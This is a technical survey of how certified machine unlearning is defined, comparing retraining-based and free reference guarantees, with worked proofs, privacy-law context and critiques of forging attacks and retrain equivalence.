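# Reference and self-referential definitions of certified machine unlearning

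## What a certified unlearning guarantee promises

Machine unlearning removes from a trained model whatever it learned from chosen training examples. An unlearning method is certified when its designers have proved a limit on how much the updated model can still reveal about the deleted examples. There are two main ways to state that limit. One compares the updated model with a reference model that never used the deleted data, and the other compares the unlearning procedure with itself under different deletion requests. Both use the same terms and the same measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

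### Why erasing the record leaves its influence behind

Suppose several hospitals pool their records to train a model that predicts when a patient will go home, and a former patient then asks them to delete her record. An engineer can remove her row from the database in minutes, but this doesn't change the model's parameters, which are numbers stored in a separate file. During training, an algorithm adjusted the parameters after reading each small batch of records, so her record shifted them slightly, and every later adjustment started from the shifted values. *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists this dependence among the reasons erasure from models is hard. The French regulator, the CNIL, calls each record's contribution "diffuse" in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’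 rights* (2026) and adds that methods for tracing it are still being researched.

Outsiders can sometimes exploit what remains. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) used the hospital case in its draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* of February 2020. A model's predictions tend to be unusually confident for people whose records it was trained on, so someone who knows a little about the patient can query the model and work out that she was in the training data, and therefore in one of those hospitals. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. In a model inversion attack, the outsider learns something new about the person. In the ICO's example, an attacker with demographic information about patients could infer their genetic markers from a model that predicted doses of an anticoagulant.

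Some records leave no recoverable trace in a model. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, point out that a model may not memorise a given record because it has too few parameters, or because of chance in the order of training. The organisation that receives a deletion request usually cannot tell whether the record left a trace, but it does not need to if it has a proof that covers every possible record.

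### What erasure law requires

In the European Union, the right to deletion comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organisation must erase personal data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies, for instance when the person withdraws the consent on which the processing was based. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some kinds of research. The article does not mention machine learning models, so regulators have had to work out how it applies to them.

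Papers on unlearning often cite the ICO's 2020 draft for the view that erasure may require retraining or deleting the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes the draft's sentence on this as guidance on machine-learning models in general. In the draft, the sentence applies only to models that store training examples by design, such as support vector machines, which keep a few key examples to classify new ones. For other models, the ICO wrote that erasing training data does not entail erasing the models built on it, unless those models contain the data or someone can use them to infer it.

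The ICO kept both the sentence and its limits in the chapter *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* of its later *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023). The ICO concedes that when a model leaks data by accident, the right to erasure may be "difficult or impossible" to exercise, and that an organisation may be unable to tell whether a request has any basis unless the person provides evidence. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that since 12 May 2026 the UK Information Commissioner has had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code was still unfinished in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

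European regulators have gone further, at least in principle. The EDPB, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a developer processed data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective response to an erasure request, but accepts that a developer may refuse to retrain when the cost is disproportionate and instead use filters that block certain outputs.

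Grasshoff and colleagues cite a legal argument by Juliussen and colleagues that Article 17 entitles a person to full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, since certified methods do have proofs, but nobody has settled which proof, with which numbers, would satisfy Article 17. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues wrote that unclear regulation made it hard to argue for one kind of certificate over another, and guidance issued since then has not resolved this difficulty.

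### The learner, the unlearner and the data

The learner, A, is the training procedure that turns a dataset into a model. The forget set, F, contains the training examples to delete, and the retained data, R, are the rest. Before the deletion request, the developer has A(R ∪ F), the model trained on all the data. The unlearner, U, takes that model and the request and returns an updated model.

Most unlearners also need stored information about the training data, such as a few statistics saved during training or the whole dataset. A guarantee proved for an unlearner that has the whole dataset may not hold for one that doesn't. Notation varies between papers. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026), for example, uses U for the forget set and Ā for the unlearner.

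Retraining means running the learner from scratch on only the retained data, which gives A(R). It is the obvious way to delete data, and it works well for small models. Mercuri and colleagues estimate that retraining a large model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Shrishak notes that the developer must also still have the training data.

### Why the guarantee compares distributions

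Training is partly random because the algorithm usually starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order. When many processors work in parallel, their timing can also affect the result. A developer who runs the same learner twice on the same data, without the patient's record, therefore gets two different models, so it makes no sense to require the unlearner to return "the" retrained model.

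Shrishak, drawing on work by Thudi and colleagues, observes that two training sets with no record in common can produce models with similar parameters. A model's close resemblance to a retrained one is therefore weak evidence of unlearning, since the deleted data might still have shaped its parameters.

Definitions of certified unlearning treat the output of a randomised procedure as a probability distribution over all the models it could return. A(R) stands for this distribution, and one training run is a single draw from it. A guarantee compares two such distributions. It is a property of the procedure, so nobody can verify it by inspecting a finished model.

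### (ε, δ)-indistinguishability

Let P and Q be two distributions over models. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes, both of these inequalities hold:

P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ

Q(S) ≤ e^ε · P(S) + δ

The pair (ε, δ) is the budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. With both at zero the distributions are identical.

Suppose S is the set of all models that predict the patient's length of stay to within an hour, and Q gives S a probability of 10%. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, P must give S a probability between 3.7% and 27%. The same relative bounds apply to every other set, including the one an attacker would find most useful.

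The budget is easier to judge as a limit on what an observer can conclude. Suppose she receives one model, knows exactly how both procedures work, and wants to know whether the model came from P or from Q. By Bayes' rule, her odds after seeing the model are her earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of what she saw. At δ = 0 that ratio is at most e^ε. If she began at even odds, her confidence in P can therefore rise to at most

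e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The table lists this ceiling for several values of ε, with a second column for an observer who initially gave P a 10% probability.

| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% | 94% |

At ε = 5, the proof is still valid, but it protects almost nobody in the worst case. A real attacker may succeed far less often than the bound allows, but the certificate alone gives no reason to rely on that.

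Gupta and colleagues keep only one of the two inequalities because they want to prevent an observer from becoming confident that the developer did not retrain, but do not mind if she becomes confident that the developer did. When comparing two certificates, it helps to check whether each uses one inequality or both.

The parameter δ allows for rare outcomes in which the ratio exceeds e^ε. A small δ hardly affects an observer's average accuracy. At even odds, an observer who guesses as well as possible is right with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which for ε = 1 is about 73% whether δ is zero or 0.001. But a guarantee with a small ε is still weak if δ is too large, because the harm lies in the rare outcomes. For example, an unlearner that publishes the deleted record once in a thousand runs and otherwise leaves no trace of it meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Over 10,000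 separate deletions, it would expose about ten people.

Because the inequalities cover every set of outcomes, they hold against an observer with unlimited computing power and any amount of background knowledge. They also hold after further processing. If the distributions over parameters are indistinguishable, so are the distributions over any predictions computed from those parameters, provided the computation does not use the deleted data. However, indistinguishable predictions do not guarantee indistinguishable parameters. Mercuri and colleagues define certified removal for the model's prediction on one input at a time, and an observer who can combine many predictions may learn more than such a bound suggests.

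The bound also covers only the updated model. Someone who saved a copy of the old model can compare the two, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that recovered deleted training data this way, even after exact unlearning.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies the same comparison to training. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if M(D) and M(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. This protects every person in the data from the start, without a deletion request.

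Definitions of "differing in one record" vary. Heinzler and colleagues add or remove a record, while others replace one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so at δ = 0 a budget of ε under the first convention can become 2ε under the second.

If the learner is differentially private, the model trained with the patient's record has nearly the same distribution as a model trained without it. The developer can then answer her request by deleting the stored row without changing the model. When δ = 0, the privacy budget for a request that covers k records grows to kε, so a learner with ε = 0.1 gives ε = 1 for ten records and a useless ε = 100 for a thousand. The learner must also add enough noise to protect every record in every possible dataset, which usually reduces accuracy.

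Shrishak argues that deletion is still necessary under differential privacy, because a record's contribution becomes small but not zero, and suggests retiring and retraining the model once enough deletion requests have built up. If any contribution above zero is too much, every certificate with a positive ε also fails, and only exact methods are left.

### Exact, certified and heuristic methods

An unlearning method is exact when its output has the same distribution as the output of retraining, with ε and δ both zero. Retraining is exact by this definition. SISA, which takes less computation, is also exact, at least when people choose their deletions without regard to the published models. It splits the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and after a request retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted record.

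Certified approximate methods change the existing model and come with a proof that the result meets a stated budget (ε, δ). Heuristic methods also change the existing model, for example by briefly training it further so that it performs badly on the forget set, but they offer only measurements as evidence. A common measurement is the success rate of a membership inference attack, where a result near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, counts as a pass. Shrishak considers this unreliable because a well-built model may resist the attack before any unlearning. Mercuri and colleagues also hold that measurements alone are not enough where privacy is at stake.

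The strength of a certified method's guarantee depends on its budget and on which two distributions the proof compares. Legal and policy writing tends to group certified and heuristic methods together as "approximate unlearning". Shrishak does so and concludes that approximate methods lack strong guarantees, which is fair for heuristic methods but not necessarily for certified ones.

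## Stating the guarantee against a reference model

In reference unlearning, the unlearner's output must be indistinguishable from the output of a reference algorithm that never sees the forget set. Some researchers use a strict form, in which the reference must be the original learner run on the retained data, while others use a loose form, in which it can be any algorithm that sees only the retained data.

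### The two formulas

Let D be the full training set, so that D = R ∪ F, and let P ≈ Q mean that P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. An unlearner U satisfies the retraining reference for a learner A if, for every dataset D and every forget set F within it,

U(A(D), F, D) ≈ A(R).

U satisfies the free reference for A if there is an algorithm Ā such that, for every D and every F,

U(A(D), F, D) ≈ Ā(R).

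Ā can be any randomised procedure whose only input is the retained data. Defining it is enough to show that someone could have produced models with this distribution without the deleted records, so nobody has to run it.

An unlearner that satisfies the retraining reference also satisfies the free reference with the same budget, because A itself can serve as Ā. The reverse does not hold. For example, an unlearner that sets every parameter to zero satisfies the free reference with ε and δ both zero, because an Ā that also returns zeros matches it exactly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, point out that their definition allows this.

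An unlearner that always returns the all-zero model fails certification against retraining, because retraining almost never produces that model. A retraining certificate therefore also limits the loss of accuracy. For example, if retraining gives an unusable model 1% of the time, an unlearner with ε = 1 gives one with probability at most 2.7% plus δ. Under the free reference, the developer has to establish accuracy separately.

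### Why one reference must serve every forget set

In the free-reference formula, "there is an algorithm Ā" comes before "for every D and every F". Reversing this order makes the guarantee worthless.

If the reference program may depend on the forget set, an unlearner that deletes nothing and returns A(D) unchanged would receive a perfect certificate. For the hospital patient's request, someone could write a reference program that contains her record in its code. The program receives only the retained data R, adds her record and runs the learner, so its output has exactly the distribution of A(D). A similar program exists for every other forget set. Golatkar and colleagues give essentially this example to explain why their reference must not depend on the forget set.

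The trick fails if Ā must be fixed before anyone chooses F. Suppose two datasets share the retained data R and differ only in the patient to be deleted. Ā(R) is the same distribution for both, and it must be close to the unlearner's output on each. An unlearner that does nothing can therefore pass only if the learner's output barely depends on which patient was in the data. Ā may still depend on A and U, which the developer fixes in advance.

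A phrase such as "an algorithm with no access to the forget set" doesn't specify the order of the quantifiers, so it is safer to write them out. The inequalities also need to be stated for sets of outcomes. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) puts the quantifiers in the right order but states the two inequalities for single outcomes. Its unlearner adds Gaussian noise, so every single outcome has probability zero and the inequalities as written hold trivially. Its proofs do bound the probabilities of sets, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) restates the definition that way.

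### Where the two forms come from

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, studied how to delete records quickly from k-means clustering, a method that sorts data points into groups. They required the result of a deletion to have exactly the same distribution as the output of the original learner run without the deleted record. This is the retraining reference with ε = δ = 0, for one record at a time. Their appendix adds an approximate version, in which the unlearner may return a model from any given set at most 1/δ times as often as retraining would. Their δ corresponds to e^(−ε) in other definitions, and their definition has no additive term and no reverse inequality.

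*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) also uses retraining as the reference. It introduced the (ε, δ) version of the guarantee with both inequalities, again for one record. *Hard to Forget* (2021), a paper on attacks against such methods, restates this definition with only one of the inequalities.

Guo and colleagues also explain why numerical closeness between the unlearned and retrained parameters is not enough. In their example, each training record uses a different input feature of a linear model, and training starts with every weight at zero. A feature's weight stays at zero unless the matching record is in the data. An unlearner that shrinks this weight to a tiny value gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees a nonzero weight knows the record was in the data.

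In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) extended the retraining reference to long sequences of additions and deletions. They also introduced a publishing function, which turns the developer's internal model into the one outsiders see, usually by adding noise. Their guarantee compares the published versions of the updated model and a retrained one.

The free reference developed alongside these definitions. In 2019 Golatkar and colleagues already allowed "another function" to serve as a certificate of forgetting, as long as it did not depend on the forget set. Their reference is obtained by training on the retained data with the original learner and then applying this function to the parameters. This allows more freedom than plain retraining but less than an arbitrary Ā. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log of the probability ratio,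 rather than by an (ε, δ) budget. Koloskova and colleagues presented the full free reference as a way to unify earlier definitions.

*When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) named the free-reference definition "(ε, δ)-Reference Unlearning". Its Definition 1 requires a reference algorithm, from a broad class of step-by-step gradient methods, for which both inequalities hold for every pair of retained and forgotten data distributions and every set of outcomes. The paper is too generous in crediting Ginart and colleagues with first introducing this definition. They did introduce the comparison of distributions with retraining, but neither of their definitions has an additive δ, a second inequality or a free choice of reference. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) divides the credit more accurately. It cites Ginart and colleagues for exact unlearning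 and Neel and colleagues for the (ε, δ) form, although Guo and colleagues had published an (ε, δ) definition for single deletions a year before Neel and colleagues.

The strict form is still common. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers apply the term "unlearning" too loosely to language models. It accepts many measures of distance but requires the baseline to be retraining on the retained data. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) also compares published models with exactly retrained ones.

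### What the author of a guarantee has to decide

Even when retraining is the reference, the learner may be unusual. Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during training, and A(R) means retraining with that term included. A developer who trained the original model without it cannot use their certificate. In the scheme of Neel and colleagues, the retrained model also receives noise before publication. Both certificates therefore compare the unlearned model with one that is noisier, and usually less accurate, than ordinary retraining would produce. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary". They would accept a different learner, or an ensemble of models, provided it never uses the forget set and gives useful models.

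The guarantee must also specify what the observer sees. Golatkar and colleagues compared parameters because nobody knew how much an attacker could recover from a model's answers alone. A guarantee about published outputs is easier to achieve but does not cover the developer's internal files. Neel and colleagues call an unlearner "perfect" if it needs no secret state, meaning that it can start each update from the previous published model. If the developer keeps secret state, an employee or a hacker who reads it may still find traces of deleted records. Neel and colleagues achieve perfect unlearning with modest extra computation for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards around it. Their techniques do not give a useful perfect unlearner for losses that are merely convex.

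The formula should list everything the unlearner reads, including any statistics saved during training. The unlearner may read the forget set, since the guarantee restricts only its output. If it may also read all the retained data, it can always retrain, and the only remaining problem is the amount of computation. Van Waerebeke and colleagues study unlearners that start from the trained model and sample only retained data. They cite a proof by Huang and Canonne that an unlearner with no access to the retained data cannot do better than differential privacy for the whole dataset.

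Finally, the guarantee needs a limit on deletions. A certificate for one record does not automatically cover a second request, because the unlearner then starts from its own earlier output rather than a freshly trained model. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case error of their method grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the developer must choose the noise for the largest number expected. They also give a version for batch removal. Neel and colleagues allow sequences of any length, but each step changes only one record. For simplicity, they assume that the dataset never shrinks below half its original size. Koloskova and colleagues allow a forget set of any size in a single request.

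### A worked certificate: noisy fine-tuning

Proofs that use retraining as the reference are simplest when the loss is strongly convex. Neel and colleagues show that retraining and updating then both stop near the same lowest point, so the publishing function only has to add enough noise to hide the small distance between them. But the loss of a neural network has many low points, and two training runs can end far apart. Koloskova and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing a more convenient reference.

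Their unlearner trains the existing model a little further on the retained data, with noise. In its main version it first shrinks the parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer than that, and then repeats this step T times:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ(clip(gₜ, C₁) + λxₜ) + noise.

Here xₜ is the current parameter vector and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on retained data, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C₁ to length C₁. The learning rate γ sets the step size, and λ pulls the parameters towards zero. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every parameter.

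The certifying algorithm, as they call the reference, is

Ā(R) = U(A(R), ∅, R).

It retrains on the retained data and then runs the same noisy fine-tuning with an empty deletion request. It never uses F, and the same Ā serves every forget set. The proof follows two imaginary runs, one starting from A(D) and the other from A(R). The argument is easiest to follow with λ = 0:

1. After the initial shrinking, both models lie within C₀ of the origin, so they are at most 2C₀ apart.
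2. Both runs apply the same update rule, because the rule uses only retained data. Two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, so each step widens the gap by at most 2γC₁. Over T steps, the noise has to hide a total gap of G = 2C₀ + 2γC₁T.
3. Noise with variance σ² can hide a shift of length a at a cost of qa²/(2σ²). The cost is in Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that has an adjustable order q and is convenient for adding up over many steps.
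4. If each step hides an equal share, G/T, the total cost is qG²/(2Tσ²). Hiding the same gap in a single step would cost T times as much.
5. A standard formula converts the Rényi bound into ε and δ. The argument works equally well with the two runs exchanged, so both inequalities hold.

The resulting theorem gives (ε, δ)-unlearning when

σ² = (9 log(1/δ) / (ε²T)) · (C₀ + γC₁T)².

The theorem makes no assumption about the learner, the shape of the loss or the number of deleted records. A second version of the method clips the whole parameter vector at every step. In its proof, ε is fixed and each noisy step multiplies δ by a factor below one.

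Once the noisy steps have reached the required budget, the developer can fine-tune on the retained data without noise. This does not weaken the certificate, because the same fine-tuning can be added to the end of Ā.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, on a random forget set of 10% of the data. They first used a network of about 20,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Both versions of the method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. The advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, where the two versions took 23 and 24 passes and retraining took 30. They also applied the method to the last layers of a larger network whose other layers were trained on public data. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

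The method can do much worse on other networks. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also found a limitation in the proof, which assumes only that the two starting models lie within C₀ of the origin and so also covers a model with random parameters. If a few steps of noisy fine-tuning reliably turn the trained model into a good one, they must do nearly as well from a random start, which would be a fast way to retrain.

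Their argument also applies to the savings on CIFAR-10. If the method reaches 40% accuracy within ten passes in nine runs out of ten, then with ε = 1 the same procedure started from random parameters can miss that target at most about 27% of the time. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the savings to information that survives from the original model, but their certificate limits how much of the savings that information can explain. A developer can check this by running the procedure from random parameters.

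*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) examined the model-clipping version on CIFAR-100 by estimating the smallest ε consistent with an attack's results. The estimate was zero, even at settings where the proof guaranteed only ε = 100,000. Either the proven bound is very loose for these models or the attack was too weak to detect what remained of the deleted data.

Dolgova and Stich propose replacing the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a bound on the distance between the models actually trained with and without the forget set, and adding noise to one block of parameters at a time. This kept accuracy much higher in their experiments. But they estimate the distance from experiments, so the certificate holds only if that estimate is right.

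## Why reliance on retraining is criticised

Few researchers doubt that a model retrained without the deleted records is free of their influence, but they disagree about whether a guarantee should depend on resembling such a model. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) summarises the criticism as two claims, that a model can match a retrained one without having unlearned anything and that it can unlearn properly without matching. Each claim is right about some definitions, depending largely on whether the definition compares single models or distributions and whether the reference must be the original learner.

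### The choice of reference looks arbitrary

Van Waerebeke and colleagues call reference unlearning "not satisfying" because the guarantee depends on a second algorithm, in practice usually retraining. They cite Georgiev and colleagues, whose criticism is milder than the citation suggests. Georgiev and colleagues describe the goal as closeness to a distribution of "safe" models, ones never trained on the forget set. They find the choice of safe distribution "somewhat arbitrary", but they still use retraining unless they state otherwise, and they see a benefit in having to name a baseline. For example, an unlearner that turns every model into a random guesser passes a membership inference test, because the guesser does equally badly on deleted and unseen records, but it fails a comparison with a reference known to be accurate.

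The charge of arbitrariness is strongest against the retraining reference. Kurmanji and colleagues cite an argument by Goel and colleagues that retraining with different settings gives a different distribution of models. Suppose a developer trained with one learning rate, and the unlearner's output exactly matches retraining with a slightly smaller one. Neither version of retraining uses the deleted data, yet only retraining at the original rate counts for the certificate.

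Retraining with the original settings reproduces what the developer would have done without the patient's record only if her record had no effect on those settings. If the developer tuned the learning rate on the full dataset, retraining at that rate can carry a trace of her record into the new model. To prevent this, the learner A has to include the tuning, so that retraining repeats it on the retained data.

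The free reference does not require choosing a particular learner, and the choice matters little once the unlearner is fixed. Suppose two algorithms, Ā₁ and Ā₂, both certify the same unlearner with δ = 0. Each algorithm's probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of the unlearner's, so the two algorithms' probabilities are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. At ε = 0.1, an observer who starts from even odds can be at most 55% confident about which algorithm produced a model. Van Waerebeke and colleagues nevertheless prefer to drop the reference and compare the unlearner with itself.

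### Some valid deletions fail the test

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, object that definitions based on retraining reject some methods that delete data perfectly well. Their example is a mechanism that returns the same untrained model for every request, which fails the comparison with retraining just as the all-zero model does. Their own definition allows comparison with any random variable independent of the deleted record, so it accepts this mechanism, as the free reference does.

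The usual reply is that such a mechanism is useless, as Chourasia and Shah themselves say, but a developer can require usefulness separately. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) does this by requiring, alongside the privacy guarantee, that an unlearner with nothing to delete return a model close to the one it received. For a fixed function Γ and any distance r, the probability that the output lies further than r from the input must be at most Γ(r). A mechanism that always returns the same model fails because it ignores its input. An unlearner that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of d parameters meets a requirement of this kind, because its output typically lands about σ√d from the input and is very unlikely to land much further away.

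The charge of uselessness does not apply to an example in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025). The learner in this example trains on a small random sample of the data and discards the rest. After a deletion request, the unlearner retrains on what is left of the sample.

Suppose the hospitals hold 100,000 records, the learner samples 1,000, and 5,000 patients ask for deletion. The sample loses about 50 records, so the updated model is based on about 950. Full retraining would draw a fresh 1,000 from the remaining 95,000. If the model stores its training examples, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, an observer can almost always tell which procedure ran by counting them. The mechanism therefore fails a definition that requires its models to be indistinguishable from retrained ones, although they are nearly as good and contain nothing about the patients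 who asked for deletion.

This mechanism satisfies the free-reference definition if the guarantee fixes the number of deletions. Ā can draw at random how many sampled records a deletion of that size would remove, then train on a random sample of retained records that is smaller by that number. This reproduces the unlearner's distribution exactly. If the number of deletions may vary, no single Ā works, because the size of the remaining sample reveals roughly how many deletions there were.

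Lu and colleagues propose a different repair, which compares everything the system stores after unlearning with what it would store after training on S′ minus the forget set, where S′ is a subset of the training data chosen before the request. They reason that an attacker can steal only what the system kept. However, S′ may depend on the whole training set, including records that people later delete. For example, a learner might keep only record a if a certain patient smokes and only record b if she does not. When she asks for deletion, the unlearner does nothing. This satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero, since training on the kept record alone gives the same stored data as before. Yet anyone who knows the rule can tell from that record whether she smoked. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that S′ leaks no more about the deleted records than the full retained data does, but the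 proof overlooks the information in the choice of S′.

### Deterministic retraining leaves nothing to approximate

Some learners are deterministic, meaning the same data always give the same model. Suppose a learner predicts every patient's length of stay as the average in the training data, and the retained records average 5 days. A(R) then puts all its probability on 5. Suppose also that the unlearner returns 5 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 days.

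Let S be the set that contains only the number 5. A continuous distribution gives any single number probability zero, so

P(A(R) ∈ S) = 1 and P(U ∈ S) = 0.

One of the two inequalities in the definition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which fails for every finite ε unless δ is at least 1, and every method meets the definition when δ = 1. The other inequality fails in the same way on the set of all numbers except 5, so a definition that keeps only one of them is no easier to meet. The developer retrained if and only if the number is exactly 5, so an observer can tell whether retraining took place, even though the difference is irrelevant for predicting a hospital stay.

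If retraining always returns the same model θ\*, the unlearner must return exactly θ\* with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the value of ε. The definition then amounts to exact unlearning with a failure rate of at most δ. This is easy for an average, where the developer can subtract the deleted value from the sum and divide again, but most models have no such shortcut. Rounding numbers on a computer doesn't help, because a rounded noisy output must still equal θ\* almost every time.

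The remedy is to add noise to the reference as well. Suppose the unlearner's average is at most 0.01 days from the correct one before noise, and both procedures add Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01 days. The density of this noise falls by a factor of e for every 0.01 days from its centre, so moving the centre by up to 0.01 days changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e. The two published averages are therefore indistinguishable with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

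Both the random term that Guo and colleagues add to the loss and the publishing function of Neel and colleagues supply this kind of noise. Radić and colleagues retrain and then run the unlearner with an empty request so that their definition can cover deterministic learners. This objection affects only the retraining reference, since noisy retraining is a valid Ā. It does not apply even to the strict form if the noise counts as part of the learner.

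### The same model can come from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, give the argument for Shrishak's point that different training data can lead to similar parameters. They compare training to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder can leave the castle as it is and give her the other friend's unused brick.

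Thudi and colleagues describe an attack called forging, which works on the log of a training run. The log lists the parameters at every step and the batch of records that produced the next step. A dishonest developer finds each batch that contained the deleted record and searches the remaining data for a substitute with almost the same average gradient. Since the gradient determines the next step, the altered log leads to the same final model. A verifier who recomputes the steps gets the expected results, within a small tolerance for rounding errors, and finds no sign of the deleted record, so the developer seems to have retrained even though the model has not changed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be verified only from the algorithm, never from the finished parameters.

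This objection is decisive against any definition that counts a model as unlearned when training on the retained data could have produced its parameters. Definitions that compare distributions are stricter. Suppose training on all the data produces a model from some set once in a thousand runs, while retraining does so once in a billion. Both procedures can produce these models, but the probabilities differ by a factor of a million, so a certificate with δ = 0 would need ε of at least 13.8. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also uses the distribution of retrained models as its reference, so it does not need retraining to have a unique result.

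Thudi and colleagues try to extend their argument to distributions. A developer could draw substitute batches from the retained data with probabilities chosen so that the distribution over logs matches that of the original training. The retraining reference excludes this procedure because the original learner does not choose its batch probabilities this way. Setting the probabilities also requires knowing which original batches each substitute replaces, including those with the deleted record. The free reference excludes that as well, because Ā must be fixed before anyone chooses the forget set.

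Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees about models, but add that someone must still verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm. That requirement applies to both forms of reference unlearning and to any other definition that describes a procedure.

Forging is also harder to use for fraud in practice than it first appeared. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the parameters vary when someone honestly recomputes a training step. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a sensible tolerance would catch them. Baluta and colleagues had argued that verifiers should allow no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic, and proved that existing attacks cannot reach zero error. Suliman and colleagues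 consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. They also studied whether a better attack could match a gradient exactly. In a simple neural network, infinitely many substitute batches may do so, but most are not valid data, for instance because a pixel value falls outside the range 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible.

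### Unlearning without the retained data

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that retraining is an ill-posed target for many methods used on language models. They call an unlearned model retrain-equivalent if its predictions on a test set are close, on average, to those of a retrained model. Developers train language models in stages, such as instruction following, factual knowledge and safety, and the order of these stages affects the result, but many unlearning methods use only the forget set and no information about that order.

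Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than data. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, and both then unlearn by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set. Each step multiplies the difference between the two parameter vectors by the matrix

I + (2η/k)XᵀX,

where X holds the k inputs in the forget set and η is the step size. In every direction that the forget set covers, the difference grows exponentially. At 10% per step, for example, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions eventually become so different that at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

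The experiments used five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned four datasets in sequence and then went through the same unlearning procedure. The dataset to be forgotten, which consisted of refusals to answer unsafe questions, came first, second, third or last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of these refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

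The argument depends on both orders of the stages having the same retrained model as their target. In a certified definition, the order of the stages is part of the learner, so each order has its own target. The theorem still applies to long runs, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep moving away from each other. After a few steps, however, two unlearned models may differ just because their targets differ. The experiments compared unlearned models only with one another, so they do not show how far each was from the retrained model that was its target.

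Yu and colleagues describe an "impossibility triangle" in which a method can have at most two of retrain equivalence, independence from the training history, and reliance on forget-set gradients alone. Their result does not cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or come with certificates that need more access, so it does not apply to noisy fine-tuning as Koloskova and colleagues practise it.

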